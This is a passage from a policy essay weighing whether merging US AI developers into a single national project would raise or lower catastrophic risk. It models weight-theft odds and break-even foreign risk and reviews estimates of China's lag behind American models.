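A 13-month lead is of very little use if Chinese agents copy the model's weights in the first month. Better security therefore makes the lead more useful, but a merged project would also hold the country's most valuable model, so China would try harder to steal it.

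Suppose three separate companies each have a 20 per cent chance of losing their model weights to China. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. A merged project with much better security might have only a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to the same attackers, but that might rise to 40 or 60 per cent if China made it the main target of its spies.

Criminals and smaller states could not increase their efforts as much as China could. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights to these groups, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 14 per cent, and the merged project might cut that to 1 or 2 per cent. With figures like these, a merger does more to stop weaker groups than to stop China, as Forethought expects.

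Strict security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman mention intense surveillance and computers cut off from outside networks, which could be expensive and might put off the best researchers. Even with these measures, a spy could bribe or blackmail someone on the staff.

### Forethought's conclusion and its critics

Forethought is unsure whether a single American project would increase or reduce racing with China. Its best guess is that the race would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the model weights. On this view, a merger would do little to prevent AI from taking control or to help the United States reach AGI first. Because the benefits seem so small and Forethought worries about concentrated power, it is on balance against merging.

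Forethought holds this conclusion tentatively, and says readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good. China might have too few chips to respond effectively, or the United States might merge its companies surprisingly well. In either case, the American lead would grow and the race might ease. Forethought might also be wrong that the government could secure and regulate several companies.

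Some critics expect a merger to calm companies more than it alarms other countries. One suggested that the government could present the project as a global effort, invite talent from every country and publicly commit to using AGI only for certain purposes. Another participant in that discussion replied that the American government's loudest message about AI is that it wants to stay ahead of China. An invitation would not reassure Beijing much while that was the message.

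Another critic thinks a merger would mainly slow progress, and massively. The critic cites nuclear fusion, where many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, and says progress became very slow once the field centralised. Others doubt that centralisation caused the slowdown, since fusion may have centralised because it was so difficult. If an AI merger did slow progress this way, China would have less reason for alarm, but the American lead would shrink.

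A more technical objection is that Forethought compares the two arrangements on the same date, when the merged project would have the more capable AI. The critic would rather compare them at the same level of capability, because most of the dangers depend on what the AI can do. This weakens the worry about theft, since thieves would be just as determined to steal from separate companies once their models were as good. But the merged project would reach each dangerous level earlier, with less time for safety research beforehand.

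### How much foreign risk would cancel the gain

Let h be the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by a country's own developers, and f the chance of one caused by foreign developers. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)

Suppose h is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent. The total is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. A merger lowers the home risk to h′, but it may raise the foreign risk to f′ and add a risk d of permanent dictatorship. The total risk stays the same when

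f′ = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − f) / ((1 − h′)(1 − d))

This is the break-even point. If the foreign risk rises further than this, the merger has made the world more dangerous.

| Home risk after the merger | Added risk of dictatorship | Total risk if foreign risk stays at 10 per cent | Break-even foreign risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | None | 17.2 per cent | 21.7 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 5 per cent | 21.3 per cent | 17.6 per cent |
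| 17 per cent | None | 25.3 per cent | 13.3 per cent |
| 17 per cent | 5 per cent | 29.0 per cent | 8.7 per cent |

If the merger cuts the home risk to 8 per cent and creates no risk of dictatorship, the foreign risk can more than double before the benefit disappears. If the home risk falls only to 17 per cent, a 3.3-point rise in the foreign risk cancels the benefit. If the merger also adds a 5 per cent risk of dictatorship in this second case, it does harm even if China does not react, because the foreign risk would have to fall below its existing 10 per cent for the merger to break even.

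The result depends most on how far the merger reduces home risk. A one-point change in home risk affects the result only slightly more than a one-point change in the risk of dictatorship, but people disagree far more widely about the fall in home risk. In one of the racing models, a developer without rivals takes no risks, while in another it accepts a 22 per cent chance of disaster for profit. The starting level of foreign risk makes less difference. If a merger cut home risk to 8 per cent, foreign risk could rise by 11.7 points from a starting level of 10 per cent, or by 9.1 points from 30 per cent, before total risk was higher than without the merger.

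The case for a merger also depends on the alternative, which could be regulation rather than an unregulated race. Suppose a common rule could cut the home risk from 20 to 11 per cent without merging the companies or alarming China. A merger that cut the home risk to 8 per cent would then be only 3 percentage points better at home. Even ignoring the danger of dictatorship, it would raise total risk if it pushed the foreign risk above 12.9 per cent. If regulation would work well, even a mild Chinese reaction could therefore make a merger the riskier choice.

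The two risks are probably not independent. If both countries train their models by the same methods, the same hidden fault could make both sets of models dangerous. If the risks overlapped completely, the total risk would be the larger of the two, which starts at 20 per cent. A merger that cut the home risk to 17 per cent would then lower the total as long as the foreign risk stayed below 20 per cent, rather than 13.3 per cent. With shared faults, it therefore takes a larger rise in foreign risk to cancel a small improvement at home than the table suggests.

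### How far ahead the United States is

Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. In April 2026, the *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the American government agency NIST, estimated that this leading Chinese model was about eight months behind.

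More recent figures compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI calculated in May that they had been four months behind closed models on average since January. For hacking alone, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December it found that the gap had broadly held. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the October model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched an Anthropic model from June on three new tests.

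Other figures measure the gap in scores rather than time, and on these the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7 per cent, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent. If the best models improve their scores by only half a per cent a month, a 3 per cent gap still equals six months of progress.

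The gap also depends on the task. American and British testers examined an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

Even the estimate of the American lead in months depends partly on the method, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimate may be too high or too low depending on whether one matches a Chinese model with the American model just above it or just below it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's progress and compare the curves.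 Comparisons of public models may also understate the lead if American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

A lead of about half a year over China would give the United States time for some extra testing, but not for a pause of several years. However, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. Chinese progress comes partly from China's own chips, researchers and data, and partly from American technology, through smuggled chips, spying and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

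If half of China's progress came from American technology and that half stopped when American companies paused, China would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. In practice, it could keep copying existing American models for a while, but this would not take it far beyond them. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to China's progress and companies could do more to prevent it. The United States could try to prevent distillation without merging any companies.

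### How China has responded to American controls

American limits on chip exports come closest to testing how China reacts to pressure. Chinese laboratories have responded partly by getting more out of each chip, and *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes them as narrowing the gap with American laboratories through efficiency. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts think this is not the only reason the gap has narrowed.

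Export controls may be working better now. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

This gives some support to the possibility, which Forethought left open, that China lacks the chips to respond to an American merger in kind. China might still respond in ways that don't require more chips, such as stealing model weights or blockading Taiwan. A chip shortage would also give Beijing a stronger reason to pool the chips it has. And export controls are a limited guide to how China would react to a national project to build superintelligence, which it might see as a much greater threat.

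### Whether either country is moving towards a single project

The publicly known AI industry in both the United States and China still consists of competing companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China. The Associated Press (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks.

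According to Katzke and Futerman, the 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project had had little influence on US policy by that December. They wrote that most American policymakers wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. The government has since intervened more, making Anthropic withdraw two models and discussing government shares in AI companies. But it could own part of several companies and still leave them competing with one another.

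Some people expect the companies to merge eventually because training the largest models costs so much. Forethought argues that high costs make fewer projects likely, but not necessarily a single one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could also get the military help it wanted through contracts, as it does with aircraft makers.

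How China might react is harder to predict because it has more developers. Suppose ten Chinese laboratories shared China's computing power equally, and three American laboratories did the same with America's. Merging would give the American project three times the computing power of each original laboratory, and the Chinese project ten times. China would therefore have more to gain from copying an American merger, but it would have to combine many more rival companies and perhaps different kinds of chips.
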